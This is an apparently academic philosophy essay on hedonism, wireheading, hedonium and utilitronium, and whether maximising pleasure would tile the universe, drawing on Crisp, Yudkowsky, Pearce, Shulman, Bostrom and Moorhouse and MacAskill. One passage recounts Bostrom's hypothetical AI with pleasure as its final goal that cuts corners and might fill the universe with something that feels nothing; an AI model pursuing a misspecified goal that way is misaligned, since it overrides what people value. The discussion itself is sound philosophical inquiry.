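The hedonist can answer that a disappointed listener hasn't been given the same pleasure. She can also say that the child is mistaken because adult life has greater pleasures than cake. That is probably true of cake, but a hedonist has to add that if the cake did feel better than anything else ever would, the child should stay where she is. Kraut replies that being fully satisfied with your experience doesn't show that you are living as well as you could.

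Other critics think the wireheader lacks agency, since her bliss doesn't depend on anything she does. Crisp suggests that anyone who thinks morality is about what happens, rather than who brings it about, should be wary of this objection. But even if it doesn't matter morally which doctor cures malaria, curing it may be one of the best things in that doctor's life. Crisp also suggests that a choice may be worth more than the enjoyment it brings only if it is free in a way that nobody's choices are. If so, this would count against the value of ordinary agency as well as in favour of the wireheader. But most people don't seem to rely on a theory of free will when they value what they have done.

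His more interesting reply is that how valuable an achievement seems depends on what we compare it with. Writing *War and Peace* is a small thing beside creating a universe, and doing physics at Einstein's level might not seem so valuable if everyone were as clever as he was. A hot bath feels just as good whatever other people can do. This is a fair point against valuing achievement for being exceptional, but it has less force against valuing understanding, because a woman who has worked out why the planets move as they do understands it no less if everybody else does too.

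A wireheader may also lack love. The current might give her exactly the feeling of being in love, but she would not be in love with anybody or want anybody's life to go well. Crisp's hedonist can appeal to the "paradox of hedonism", the observation that people who aim only at their own happiness tend to get less of it. A sensible hedonist will therefore care about her friends for their own sake, much as a sensible utilitarian will follow a rule against lying without calculating each time. This explains well why a hedonist should value friendship in ordinary life, but the explanation fails once she has a reliable wire. If her happiness no longer depends on having friends, a hedonist has to regard her attachment to them as a habit that no longer serves its purpose.

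Finally, a wireheader's emotions may not fit what is happening to her, as fear fits danger and grief fits loss. If her sister dies and she feels as wonderful as ever, her feelings are no longer responding to her life. This is true even though a bliss that isn't about anything can't be mistaken in the way that pride in an imaginary success can. A hedonist can reply that a fitting emotion may still do you no good. Terror fits an attack by a tiger, but the victim gains nothing from it unless it helps her escape. Grief is a harder case, because many people wouldn't want to feel nothing when someone they love dies. Kraut thinks that sadness and frustration can deepen a life when they form part of a larger whole. But people may hold on to grief out of loyalty to the dead, without thinking that it makes their own lives better.

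### Valuing things outside your own head

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, tries to show in *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* that people can value discovery or friendship for its own sake. A hedonist may suspect that they really value the happiness it brings. Yudkowsky describes meeting the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery and be so much more fun that real research couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take them, and each man was surprised by the other.

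Yudkowsky accepts that the things we choose usually make us happy, but happiness needn't be our only reason for choosing them. If he takes ibuprofen while writing a blog post, he wants to get rid of his headache, but he may also want to get on with the post. To reduce all value to happiness, a hedonist would have to show that happiness is the only result anyone cares about for its own sake, not just that it usually results from our choices. Yudkowsky adds that if we acted only for our own happiness, it would be hard to explain how we could care about anyone else's except as a means to our own.

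He values a real discovery together with a person who takes joy in it, and the pill provides only the joy. He doesn't claim that things can be good with no minds around, and a screensaver that produced beautiful pictures in a closed room would be worth nothing to him. He would be disturbed if people fell in love with "mindless wallpaper" in a simulated world, even if they never found out that nobody was there. He wouldn't enter such a world himself, even if a pill would make him forget that he had. He also cares whether people reached a happy state through their own efforts or because someone was secretly manipulating them.

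Yudkowsky convincingly describes what many people value, but a hedonist about well-being can agree with nearly all of it. She can say that he would refuse the pill, that his refusal is consistent, and that he would have been better off taking it. People often turn down things that would be good for them. Some of his examples also concern how he wants humanity's future to go rather than what benefits him. These examples count against welfarism, the claim that well-being is the only thing of value, at least as much as against hedonism.

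Yudkowsky's post weakens one common argument for hedonism, that pleasure must be the only good because it is the only thing anybody really wants. If people want other things too, a hedonist needs another reason to say that those things aren't good for them.

### Who enjoys the result?

Suppose somebody gives Yudkowsky the pill against his will, and also rewires him so that he no longer cares about real discoveries. He is now delighted and doesn't want to go back. A critic can say that the man who objected has been partly replaced, because the man who enjoys the result has his body and memories but lacks some of the values that made him who he was. If we killed him and built a happiness machine from his atoms, the machine's bliss would clearly not benefit him. The critic thinks rewiring him lies somewhere between this and an ordinary benefit, depending on how much of him is left.

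In a milder hypothetical case, a woman learns that she will develop dementia in five years. It will make her slightly happier than she is now, and it will make nobody else less happy. Most people would dread this, but a hedonist has to call it slightly good news.

The hedonist can point out that people's values change all the time. A boy who despises family life may be a devoted father twenty years later, and nobody says that another person has replaced him. The critic may answer that the father changed through experience and learning, whereas someone altered Yudkowsky's brain directly. But direct methods don't always seem sinister. Helen Mayberg's patients had electrodes in their brains to relieve depression, and if their wishes changed as they recovered, few of us would think that they had lost part of themselves. They had wanted to recover, and recovery presumably gave them back things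 they cared about. The important difference seems to be whether the change serves what the person already values, rather than whether it is made directly.

If that is right, the objection is very strong against forced wireheading and much weaker against other kinds. It has little force in the case of someone who freely chooses a higher hedonic set-point and still cares about her work and her children, and like other objections about loss, it doesn't apply to newly created happiness machines. A total hedonistic utilitarian can also accept that the rewired Yudkowsky is a different person, because on her view it makes no difference who has the pleasure. But she would then have to justify the rewiring by the amount of pleasure in the world, and could no longer claim that it was for Yudkowsky's own good.

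### Explaining the reaction away

Hedonists can also try to explain why wireheading looks so bad without admitting that it lacks anything. Perhaps we can't imagine the bliss, and instead picture the wireheader from outside, slumped in a chair with a vacant smile, and reject what looks like a stupor. Somebody listening to music with her eyes closed may look much the same. Crisp's example of a drunk in a warm bath encourages us to picture a stupor.

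This is plausible, but it causes a problem for hedonists too. Their main argument is that we learn that pleasure is good by attending to it, but nobody has felt the wireheader's bliss, so hedonists have to extrapolate from ordinary pleasures. That seems reasonable, since we also assume that an agony worse than any we have felt would be terrible. But a critic can agree that the bliss would feel better than anything she has known and still object that the wireheader loves nobody and understands nothing.

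People may also associate wireheading with addiction and neglect, because the famous cases involve starving rats and a woman who ignored her family. A survey could test this, but none seems to have asked people whether they would accept a safe electrode that gave them lasting pleasure. The closest questions are Kelly Inglis's about a future of heroin-like pleasure and Hindriks and Douven's about an experience pill, but neither isolates the effect of these associations.

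A third explanation is disgust, which helps people avoid rotten food and disease but which they also feel towards those they look down on. Writing on pleasure often features animals that people consider low or dirty, including Carlyle's pigs, Plato's shellfish and the "undignified wirehead rats" of Pearce's essay. A reader who recoils from these may be reacting to squalor and low status, which have nothing to do with how good a life is for the one living it. Many people admire a monk who sits motionless in rapture for hours, though he does about as little as a wireheader. But they may admire him because they think he is in touch with God, in which case they still believe that a feeling is better when it has the right object. Disgust also does not explain why someone who calmly compares two pleasant lives would choose Haydn's.

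Some of these explanations would also discredit the belief that pleasure is good. The first two would not, because they concern mistakes about what wireheading would be like, and we know ordinary pleasure first-hand. The problem arises when hedonists claim that we have our other values only because those values were once useful, as in Crisp's evolutionary explanation of why we value accomplishment. Crisp admits in his draft that pleasure has an evolutionary history too, but he thinks its value depends less on other people's opinions, since all human beings have sought pleasure, while some cultures seem to have cared little for individual achievement.

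That all humans seek pleasure is weak evidence that it is good, since evolution would have favoured pleasure-seekers whether or not it was good. Almost everyone cares more about their own children than about strangers', but utilitarians don't conclude that their own children matter more. In *Rossian pluralism egoism and pleasure*, a later paper about a different dispute, Crisp (2016) argues that evolution casts no more doubt on the principle of looking after yourself than on that of impartial benevolence. It is hard to see why pleasure should get better treatment than friendship or understanding.

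A hedonist might say that pleasure is different because, as Rawlette holds, we can observe its goodness directly and so needn't trust an instinct that evolution gave us. If Rawlette is right, the evolutionary explanation casts doubt only on beliefs that other things are good. Otherwise, a hedonist who uses evolution to dismiss the value of friendship has no good reason to exempt pleasure.

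## Why would maximising pleasure fill the universe with wireheaders?

For a total hedonistic utilitarian, the billionth happy mind adds as much value as an equally happy first one. She therefore can't stop at a few wireheaders, though someone with a different view could think that wireheaders have excellent lives and that a few are enough. The utilitarian also has to ask which arrangement of a given amount of matter and energy would produce the most pleasure, and that arrangement may not resemble a person.

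### Utilitronium, orgasmium and hedonium

The idea of turning the universe into pleasure developed largely on internet forums. On 7 June 2010 a user called PeerInfinity created an entry for "utilitronium" on the wiki of LessWrong, a site for discussing rationality and artificial intelligence. PeerInfinity noted that the concept had already come up in comments on the site. Utilitronium is matter arranged to produce the most utility, which here means whatever its maker values. For an agent that values only paperclips, utilitronium is paperclips. PeerInfinity suggested that for a classical utilitarian it would probably be computers simulating minds that feel the most pleasure a mind can feel.

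A "utilitronium shockwave" would convert all reachable matter into this material, spreading at close to the speed of light. Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, imagines this being done by von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from the matter they find and send the copies onwards. If current physics is right, he expects the accelerating expansion of the universe to stop them from spreading beyond our local supercluster of galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that a civilisation from Earth could reach much further and affect 20 billion galaxies.

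LessWrong also had an entry for "orgasmium", which PeerInfinity described as a uniform substance with limited consciousness, in a constant state of supreme bliss. An editor objected to merging it with the entry for utilitronium because utilitronium, unlike orgasmium, needn't feel anything. The site later renamed the orgasmium entry "Hedonium". According to the EA Forum's entry, *Hedonium*, Carl Shulman introduced the word in 2012. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) used it for computing hardware designed to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and called the equivalent for pain "dolorium".

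Shulman pointed out that life on Earth produces pleasure very inefficiently. The Sun gives out far more energy than living things use, and only some of what they use powers nervous systems. Evolution also limits pleasure, because animals need a mixture of rewards and punishments to guide them towards reproducing. Hardware that did not have to guide behaviour in this way could keep pleasure permanently at its maximum. He concluded that if a civilisation that had colonised the galaxy used a noticeable share of its resources for hedonium or dolorium, human and animal life would hardly affect the total amount of pleasure and pain.

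Shulman expected hedonium and dolorium to be equally efficient, so the balance of pleasure over pain would depend on how much of each a civilisation made. Simon Knutsson objects that this ignores the cost and difficulty of making the hardware, which may be lower for pain. Somebody trying to maximise pleasure wouldn't make dolorium, but a commenter on Shulman's post suggested that her rivals might threaten to make it to extort resources from her. A hedonium shockwave could therefore go badly even by hedonist standards.

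### Why one design takes everything

Suppose that a civilisation can build minds of several designs. A mind of design $j$ costs $c_j$ units of resources and adds $v_j$ units of value. The civilisation has $R$ units to spend and builds $n_j$ minds of each design. Suppose also that value is separable, which means that we can work it out parcel by parcel and add up the results, whatever the other parcels contain. The total value is then

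$$V=\sum_j n_j v_j=\sum_j (n_j c_j)\,\frac{v_j}{c_j}\;\le\; R\,\max_j \frac{v_j}{c_j}$$

Here $n_j c_j$ is the amount of resources used on design $j$, and $v_j/c_j$ is the value produced per unit of resources. The civilisation gets the largest total value by using all its resources on the design with the highest ratio, because a unit used on any other design produces less. If it can build that design anywhere, it should fill all available space with copies, which is called tiling.

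To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a civilisation has 1,000,000 units of resources. A human-like life uses 100 units and has a value of 10, so the civilisation could support 10,000 of them, with a total value of 100,000. A bliss unit, a tiny mind that does nothing but feel good, uses 1 unit and has a value of 5. The same resources would support 1,000,000 bliss units, with a total value of 5,000,000, which is 50 times as much.

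Each human-like life is twice as good as a bliss unit but takes a hundred times the resources to make. Even if every human-like life were forty times better, 10,000 of them would be worth 4,000,000, less than the 5,000,000 from using the same resources for bliss units. Without that improvement, dividing the resources equally between the two designs gives 2,550,000, which is better than making only human-like lives but much worse than making only bliss units. However many bliss units the civilisation already has, it does better by making more of them than by making people, as long as the millionth copy counts for as much as the first, which some philosophers deny.

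In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) imagines an artificial intelligence whose final goal is pleasure. To save resources, it might simulate only the reward circuitry of a brain, leaving out memory, perception and language. It might also ignore the details of individual neurons, look up the results of common computations instead of repeating them, or have many minds share most of their machinery.

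These savings are worthwhile only if they preserve the pleasure. Bostrom's machine takes any shortcut that preserves pleasure as the machine defines it, so if the definition is wrong, it might fill the universe with something that feels nothing. Pearce thinks this would certainly happen with ordinary computers. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), an interview for its thirtieth anniversary, he argues that digital computers can't have unified experiences, and admits that few people agree with him. If he is right, hedonium would have to be made of something else, perhaps living tissue. That would change the resources needed, but the civilisation would still do best to devote everything to whatever produced real pleasure most efficiently.

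### A tile of mild contentment

People tend to imagine hedonium as ecstatic, but the design with the most pleasure per unit of cost needn't be. Suppose that a mind with pleasure $h$ costs $4+h^2$ units. The 4 is the price of having a mind at all, and the rest is the price of the pleasure, which quadruples whenever the pleasure doubles. With a budget of 1,040 units, the civilisation has these options, among others:

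| Pleasure per mind | Cost per mind | Number of minds | Total pleasure | Total with a critical level of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 208 | 208 | −104 |
| 2 | 8 | 130 | 260 | 65 |
| 4 | 20 | 52 | 208 | 130 |
| 10 | 104 | 10 | 100 | 85 |

Ten ecstatic minds have a total pleasure of 100, while 130 mildly contented ones have 260. A level of 2 per mind gives the highest total. In general, if having a mind at all takes $F$ units of resources, the pleasure per unit, $h/(F+h^2)$, is highest when $h=\sqrt{F}$, so the smaller $F$ is, the milder the best tile is. If $F$ were only 0.01, the best level of pleasure would be 0.1.

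In his blog post *The potatium shockwave*, Philip Trammell (2019) applies this reasoning to robots that spread through space, copying themselves and producing pleasure. He argues that if costs are convex, meaning that each further increase in pleasure takes more resources than the last, the robots would produce more total pleasure by creating mediocre experiences on more planets than by making each planet as blissful as possible. The title probably alludes to Derek Parfit's image of a vast population living on "muzak and potatoes".

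Trammell adds that a time limit changes the result, because spreading further then brings smaller and smaller returns. The robots do better by making more intensive use of the planets they already have. The formula gives a similar result if we count the resources needed to reach new places among those needed for each mind. If that total rises from 4 to 100, the best level of pleasure rises from 2 to 10.

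The result also depends on how the resources a mind needs increase with its pleasure. If a mind needed $4+h$ units instead, pleasure per unit would keep rising as $h$ grew, and the best mind to fill the universe with would feel as much pleasure as physics allowed. Nobody knows which formula is more realistic, because nobody knows how to build a mind that feels pleasure.

This uncertainty weakens one of Pearce's suggestions about why people should find utilitronium less outrageous. He points out that nobody complains that an orgasm lasts too long or that they lose their sense of self during it, and he supposes that utilitronium would feel far better. But it might feel no better than sitting in a comfortable chair. People may also be happy to lose their sense of self during an orgasm because they expect to regain it soon.

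Subtracting a critical level from each mind's well-being raises the best level of pleasure but doesn't prevent tiling, because the civilisation still does best by making as many copies of a single design as it can. In the last column of the table, which uses a critical level of 1.5, the minds at level 1 now make the outcome worse, and the best choice is 52 minds at level 4.

### Happy lives or happy moments?

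Utilitarians usually describe a wonderful future as one with enormous numbers of happy lives, possibly simulated, in which people make friends, learn things and create art. A critic can accept the whole derivation and still object that it gives us no reason to expect lives like these. Engineers could simulate the moment when a man's girlfriend agrees to marry him and run it on a loop. For the same computing power, this would probably produce much more pleasure than simulating the years in which the couple got to know each other.

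Giving simulated people company may also use too many resources. In a shared world, the inhabitants have to keep track of one another, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. A thousand hermits, each alone on a simulated island with some trees and rocks, would have no one to keep track of. If hermits needed few enough resources, someone maximising pleasure should build them even if they were less happy than people with friends.

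The most efficient way to produce pleasure might be to simulate a butterfly's brief delight at a flower, rather than any human pleasure, an astronomical number of times. The critic finds this future close to worthless and concludes that her goal was always happy lives, not maximising pleasure as such. Pleasure was a good proxy for happy lives because everything that has felt pleasure so far has had a life.

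The critic's objection stands even if the pleasure that takes the fewest resources to produce would come with something like a life. That may be so, if nothing can feel pleasure unless it is aware of itself over time, makes plans and changes its beliefs. But somebody who would be sorry to get a universe of butterflies values something besides pleasure, whether or not such a universe is possible. An economist is in a similar position if she says that a country's output is all that matters, but admits that she wouldn't want more output if it made everybody miserable. She evidently cares about welfare and uses output to measure it, even if the two always rise together in practice.

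A hedonist who wouldn't be sorry has no reason to give up her view. She can also attribute some of the reaction to disgust or a failure of imagination, as she might with a single wireheader. So the argument is better at showing people that they aren't hedonists than that hedonism is false.

One could try to keep most of hedonism by saying that pleasure is the only good but counts only when it is part of a life. This rules out the loop and the butterflies, but the restriction needs a justification. If a life matters because it contains plans and relationships, those may be good in themselves, in which case pleasure would not be the only good. The restriction may also exclude too much, since a newborn baby makes no plans, yet most people think her pleasure counts.

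### What would happen to existing people?

The derivation treats existing people as one more use of resources. In the example, a woman who uses 100 units of resources has a life worth 10, while the same 100 units would support bliss units worth 500. If replacing her caused fear and grief worth −50, the world would still gain 440. A hedonist thinks death is bad because of the pleasure the dead person misses and the distress it causes, and more pleasure elsewhere can outweigh both. Pearce therefore objects that classical utilitarianism would require a shockwave even through a blissful civilisation.

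Pearce therefore suggests that classical utilitarianism may be a greater threat to intelligent life than negative utilitarianism. Negative utilitarians like him have a bad reputation because a world without life contains no suffering, but once nobody suffers, they have no reason to disturb a happy civilisation. This is plausible for a future without suffering, but less clear for the present, when a negative utilitarian who could end all life painlessly would seem to have a strong reason to do so. Pearce answers that only humans or their successors could ever end the suffering of wild animals, on Earth or elsewhere.

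Pearce also suggests a compromise, in which the shockwave starts outside the region where people live. This would reduce total pleasure very little. Suppose the civilisation in the example spares ten existing people, who use 1,000 of its 1,000,000 units. The total falls from 5,000,000 to 4,995,100, a loss of about 0.1%. Earth's share of 20 billion galaxies would be far smaller than that.

A strict maximiser would still prefer to convert the ten people if she could do it safely. But if they had a one in a thousand chance of stopping the whole project and leaving nothing, the expected total from trying would be 4,995,000, slightly less than from leaving them alone. She therefore has a reason to spare people as long as they could stop the project.

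People who want firmer protection can add a right not to be killed. They can then agree that a fully converted universe would be the best outcome but deny that anyone may kill to bring it about. However, if the right covers every mind that can feel, it might also forbid switching off a bliss unit or resetting it at the end of its loop.

Pearce expects most objectors not to mind what happens to lifeless matter far away. He thinks people would probably shrug if you asked them whether somebody could turn a rock on the far side of the moon into utilitronium. He is probably right about the rock, which nobody wants for anything else. But if nearly every galaxy were converted, people who hope their descendants will settle those galaxies would lose them.

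### Accepting the conclusion

Some utilitarians think that a universe of hedonium really would be best, and that we resist the idea because we can't grasp how much pleasure it would contain. A similar argument appears in the debate over what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that, for any population of happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit found an argument for it but couldn't bring himself to believe it. The philosopher Michael Huemer does believe it. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, compares three possible worlds, where a life at level 0 is neither worth living nor worth avoiding:

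- **A** contains one million people at level 100.
- **A+** contains the same million people at level 101, and another 99 million at level 1.
- **Z** contains the same 100 million people as A+, all at level 3.

A+ seems better than A, because everybody in A gains and the extra people have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because well-being is more equal and the average rises from 2 to 3. If both judgements are right, Z must be better than A. Total well-being rises from 100 million to 200 million, then 300 million, but the argument doesn't assume that the total is what matters.

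Many people still feel that Z is worse than A, and Huemer thinks two biases help to explain why. We may be imagining which world we would prefer to live in, which ignores how many other people get to live. We are also bad at grasping large numbers, which all feel much the same beyond a certain size. Huemer illustrates this with a joke about a man who is terrified because he mishears an astronomer as saying that the sun will burn out in five million years, and who relaxes when he learns that it will take five billion.

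Both biases could affect how people react to hedonium. Someone who recoils from the butterflies may be asking whether she would like to be one, and nobody can picture the difference between a million bliss units and a trillion. But a critic who thinks a looped moment of joy is worth nothing isn't underestimating a large number, because on that view any number of such moments is worth nothing.

Huemer also compares the worlds only "with respect to utility", by which he means the value they have because of their inhabitants' well-being. He assumes they are equal in other values, such as knowledge, freedom and virtue. A universe of bliss units and a universe of human-like lives would differ enormously in all of these. If his argument succeeds, it supports adding up well-being even when each individual has very little, but it gives no reason to think that well-being consists only of pleasure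 or that nothing else makes a world good.

### Would giving up hedonism prevent tiling?

Moorhouse and MacAskill show that tiling doesn't depend on hedonism. They consider linear moral views, on which the value a civilisation can achieve grows in proportion to its resources. On these views, value is separable at a large enough scale. There must then be some arrangement of matter that produces the most value per unit of resources, and the best future contains as many copies of it as possible.

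Someone who values friendship, knowledge and beauty would choose a different arrangement from a hedonist. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the best arrangement might be as large as a planet with a very long history, or as small as a simple experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. But if her view is linear, she too should want as many copies of the best planet as possible. A preference utilitarian has a similar problem, because he could design minds with one easily satisfied wish and no wish to go on existing, then satisfy that one wish.

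The later version of LessWrong's entry *Utilitronium*, by Nesov, PeerInfinity and ignoranceprior, claims that no homogeneous arrangement of matter is best for complex values. This is true at a small scale, since a planet full of different people and landscapes is not homogeneous. But complex values can still be separable, meaning that the worth of each planet doesn't depend on what is on the others. In that case, the best universe could be one of identical planets.

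A critic of hedonium can find out what she objects to by imagining a universe full of identical planets, each with exactly the civilisation she would most like to see on Earth. If she thinks this would be wonderful, she objects to hedonism, because she dislikes what the hedonist would fill the universe with. If she minds that all the planets are the same, she rejects separability, and her objection applies to anyone who simply adds up value, whatever they value. Many people probably object to both the hedonist's choice of contents and the repetition.

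She might try to avoid tiling by capping how good the universe can be, so that each further copy adds less as the total approaches the cap. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this would make much difference. The universe is probably vast and contains many other civilisations, so ours could affect only a tiny part of its total value. A small enough piece of a curve is almost straight, so the value of what we do would still be nearly linear in the resources we use.

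A limit on the value that *humanity* can add might work, if it were low enough that we could approach it without using every galaxy in the most efficient way. That would leave room for other things. But such a limit gives variety no value of its own, and it makes the worth of a good life depend on who creates it. Moorhouse and MacAskill also find that many views of this kind become extremely sensitive to small amounts of suffering, because a civilisation close to the upper limit could lose far more value than it could still gain.

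### Each side's waste

If both sides hold linear views, each will regard the other's ideal future as an almost complete waste, as Moorhouse and MacAskill point out with their example of happiness machines. In the invented example, a universe of human-like lives is worth 100,000 to a hedonist, which is 2% of a possible 5,000,000. Suppose her opponent, who values knowledge and friendship, agrees that a human-like life is worth 10 but thinks a bliss unit is worth 0.001. To him, a million bliss units are worth 1,000, or 1% of the value of 10,000 human-like lives.

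The gap could be smaller. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the best uses of resources are probably far better than most others, partly because the best experiences seem far better than typical ones. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the survey measured how intense experiences are, not how much value they produce per unit of resources. In the table above, the minds at level 10 feel five times as much pleasure as those at level 2 but are a much worse use of resources.

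Someone who is unsure which side is right may want to hedge by making some of each. If she simply maximises expected value, she won't. Suppose she thinks hedonism is 60% likely and her opponent's view 40% likely, and gives the best possible future a value of 1 on each. All bliss units then have an expected value of

$$0.6\times 1+0.4\times 0.01=0.604$$

and all human-like lives have an expected value of 0.412. An equal division gives 0.508, halfway between them, so she should still tile the universe with bliss. She could do better with a third design that both views rate fairly highly, such as people with friends and interesting work whose moods never fall below Pearce's raised baseline. If that design achieved 70% of the possible value on each view, it would beat the bliss units by 0.7 to 0.604. But she should then tile the universe with *that*.

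Her answer also depends on giving the two best futures the same value, which assumes that the stakes are equal on both views. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare several ways of putting different moral views on one scale. In one of their examples, the method determines whether a safe option or a risky one ranks higher. They regard such comparisons as very difficult and don't draw strong conclusions from them.

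People who disagree could instead divide the galaxies between them. If the hedonist fills half with bliss units and her opponent fills the other half with human-like lives, she gets 51% of the value she hoped for, far more than the 2% she would get if he took everything. Tossing a coin for the whole universe would also give her an expected value of 51%, so on a linear view she has no reason to prefer sharing to the coin. She still has a reason to prefer sharing to a war, which would use up resources that either of them could have turned into something they value.

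## Does repeating the same good experience keep adding value?

The argument for tiling assumes that the millionth bliss unit is worth as much as the first. Someone who doubts this may be picturing one mind that feels the same bliss a million times, or a million identical minds that each feel it once. A total hedonistic utilitarian values both cases equally. Other people can reject the assumption for the single mind but accept it for the million minds, because the bliss is new to each of them.

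### The same pleasure in one life

Fred Feldman imagined a man called Porky, who spends all his time on obscene sexual activities in a pigsty. Porky enjoys them greatly and never gets ill, bored or lonely. But however long he lives, his life doesn't seem very good for him compared with an ordinary one, so his case poses the same problem for hedonism as Crisp's oyster. Bramble answers that a pleasure in itself adds something to a person's life only if it feels good in a way she hasn't felt before, or hasn't felt as strongly. Porky soon runs out of new pleasures, so on Bramble's view living longer does him almost no good.

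On this view, a wire that produced one unvarying pleasure would soon stop making its user's life better. She would gain more from friends and from learning, because each friend is enjoyable in a different way, and learning algebra feels different from learning to ride a bicycle.

Bramble considers a woman who enjoys her morning coffee in the same way every day. It is hard to believe that her enjoyment is worth nothing, but he replies that many apparent repeats are subtly new, perhaps because she is in an unfamiliar café or has learned to appreciate coffee more. Even an exact repeat can relax her or keep her going until the next new pleasure. This explains why coffee is worth drinking in most lives. But a dying woman may enjoy her last cup exactly as she enjoyed the others, with nothing ahead that it could refresh her for, and Bramble has to say that it does her no good.

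He thinks a hedonist can consistently hold this view, since whether a pleasure is a repeat depends only on what the person has already felt. That seems right, but the view is hard to reconcile with Rawlette's argument that we learn pleasure is good by attending to it. If the hundredth cup feels just like the first, we should find just as much goodness by attending to it.

Timmerman and Pereira (2019), in *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False*, object that Bramble has no acceptable way to deal with pain. He could say that repeated pains keep making a life worse, although repeated pleasures don't make it better. But suppose a woman has already felt every kind of pleasure she ever will, and each remaining day will bring her 5 units of familiar pleasure and 1 unit of familiar pain. On this view, each of these pleasant days would make her life worse, so it would be best for her to die tonight.

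He could instead say that repeated pains don't count either. Suppose that two people have both felt every pleasure and every pain at full strength. One then has an eternity of bliss and the other an eternity of agony. On this view, their lives are equally good, because neither feels anything new.

Bramble treats pains like pleasures, so that the worst lives are those with a great variety of severe pains. In *Passé Pains*, he points to people who aren't bothered by some of their pains. He suggests they implicitly recognise that these pains have become "just more of the same" and have therefore stopped being bad for them. That may be true of a dull, familiar ache. But many people with migraine dread the hundredth attack as much as the second, and it would be strange to tell them that it can no longer harm them.

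### Boredom as something to keep

Repetition may also seem bad because it is boring. *Kierkegaard on the Desirability of Immortality* (2024) discusses Bernard Williams's argument that endless life would become torturously boring, unless we changed so much that we were no longer the people who had wanted it. The paper replies that Williams assumes we need new experiences to avoid boredom, when we may be able to keep enjoying old ones. A hedonist can add that boredom is an unpleasant feeling, so engineers who can install bliss in wireheaders could presumably remove their boredom too.

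A critic may answer that boredom is one of the human traits most worth keeping, because a civilisation without it might find the most exciting level of the most exciting video game and play it for the rest of its existence. She accepts some repetition. People don't need new ways to breathe, and a scientist needn't tire of changing her beliefs when she sees new evidence, because that habit leads to endless different discoveries. The critic wants novelty at the level between bodily functions and general habits of reasoning, in what people discover, play and make. She considers an activity stale once it no longer teaches you anything, even if superficial details change, such as the colour of a few pixels.

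We probably evolved to get bored because boredom made our ancestors explore. An efficient agent with a simple goal, by contrast, would look for the best method, search less and less as its discoveries became less useful, and then repeat the best method it had found. Since a rational being therefore need not want novelty, the critic has to argue that we have come to value it for its own sake, as people value sex when they don't want children.

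People differ in how much they enjoy repetition. Some play the same racing game thousands of times and love it, while others want a new story every time. Those who replay the game may notice small differences that outsiders miss, or may play mainly to be with friends. But some may simply like the repetition, and it isn't obvious why a good future should give them something else.

The critic could argue that removing boredom doesn't start you learning again, just as fixing a fuel gauge at "full" doesn't put petrol in the tank. This is a good reason not to remove boredom from people who want to learn. The hedonist can reply that a gauge is useful only if you need what it measures, and that someone with permanent bliss doesn't need to learn. The comparison therefore works only if learning is good apart from the pleasure it brings, which the hedonist denies.

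Most of us would give up some of our boredom. A music lover might want to hear her favourite piece as if for the first time, and a husband might want to be as much in love as he was at his wedding. But if you removed boredom from only one activity, you might end up doing nothing else.

### A hundred films and a hundred strangers

Suppose you would pay $15 to see a film once and $20 to see it a hundred times. Few people would call that a mistake. Now suppose you would give $100 to save one stranger's life and $130 to save a hundred. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity, and many utilitarians consider it an error because the hundredth stranger matters as much as the first. The amount you would pay hardly grows with the number in either case, so why does only one seem like an error?

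The hundredth showing of a film is plausibly worth less to you because you watch it for pleasure, and by then it gives you very little. Saving a hundredth stranger is different, because her life is worth as much to her as the first stranger's is to him, however you feel about saving them. This explains why boredom gives you a reason to pay less for the hundredth showing, but it doesn't help the critic of wireheading. If engineers removed your boredom, you would enjoy that showing as much as the first, and you would no longer have that reason. Someone who still thinks the hundredth showing is worth less must believe that novelty matters in itself.

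The comparison also means that a utilitarian needs an argument for counting lives one by one that does not also show we should watch a film a hundred times. If strangers' lives mattered because we feel good about saving them, the hundredth life could reasonably count for less once that feeling had faded, as with the film. The utilitarian can say instead that each stranger has their own life to lose. This is convincing when the strangers are different people, but less obviously so if they are exact copies.

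### Do identical brains share one experience?

*The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* describes copies of a mind that don't influence one another but never diverge, because they run the same deterministic program on the same inputs. In its example, a being tells you that all humans live in a simulation, and that a hundred identical copies of the simulation exist across the universe. If somebody switched off ninety-nine of them, the people in the last one would notice nothing and would still have every thought the others would have had, but ninety-nine worlds full of people might have died.

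Whether repeating a good experience adds value depends partly on how many experiences there are. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences that feel alike (Duplication) or share a single one (Unification). He leaves open whether there would be two persons.

Bostrom defends Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so a hedonist would have no reason to avoid it. He finds it far-fetched that torturing somebody could be less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists elsewhere.

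The problem becomes much worse if the universe is infinite, which Bostrom thinks quite likely. Random processes have some tiny chance of producing a human brain in any given state, so in an infinite universe every possible human experience would occur somewhere, whatever we did. Under Unification, a man who hit his thumb with a hammer would add no pain to the universe, because exactly that pain would already exist. Nobody could cause pleasure or pain, so an ethics concerned with such effects could not guide our choices.

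He adds that Unification would make your experiences depend on what exists in distant galaxies. Your brain might begin to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state found nowhere else, and stop at 10:34. Unification would also undermine ordinary evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the early universe at about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers with faulty instruments would read 3.1. We can trust our reading because accurate observers vastly outnumber those with faulty instruments, but Unification would remove this difference in numbers by counting each possible experience only once.

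In a mailing-list reply, Bruno (2008) called the argument from ethics "wishful thinking". He thought ethics could survive even if every experience occurs, because some histories are rarer than others. Bruno is right that a theory isn't false just because it would make our choices pointless. But Bostrom thinks the question of whether there is one experience or two gets part of its meaning from such ethical consequences. His argument about evidence also doesn't rely on what we want to be true.

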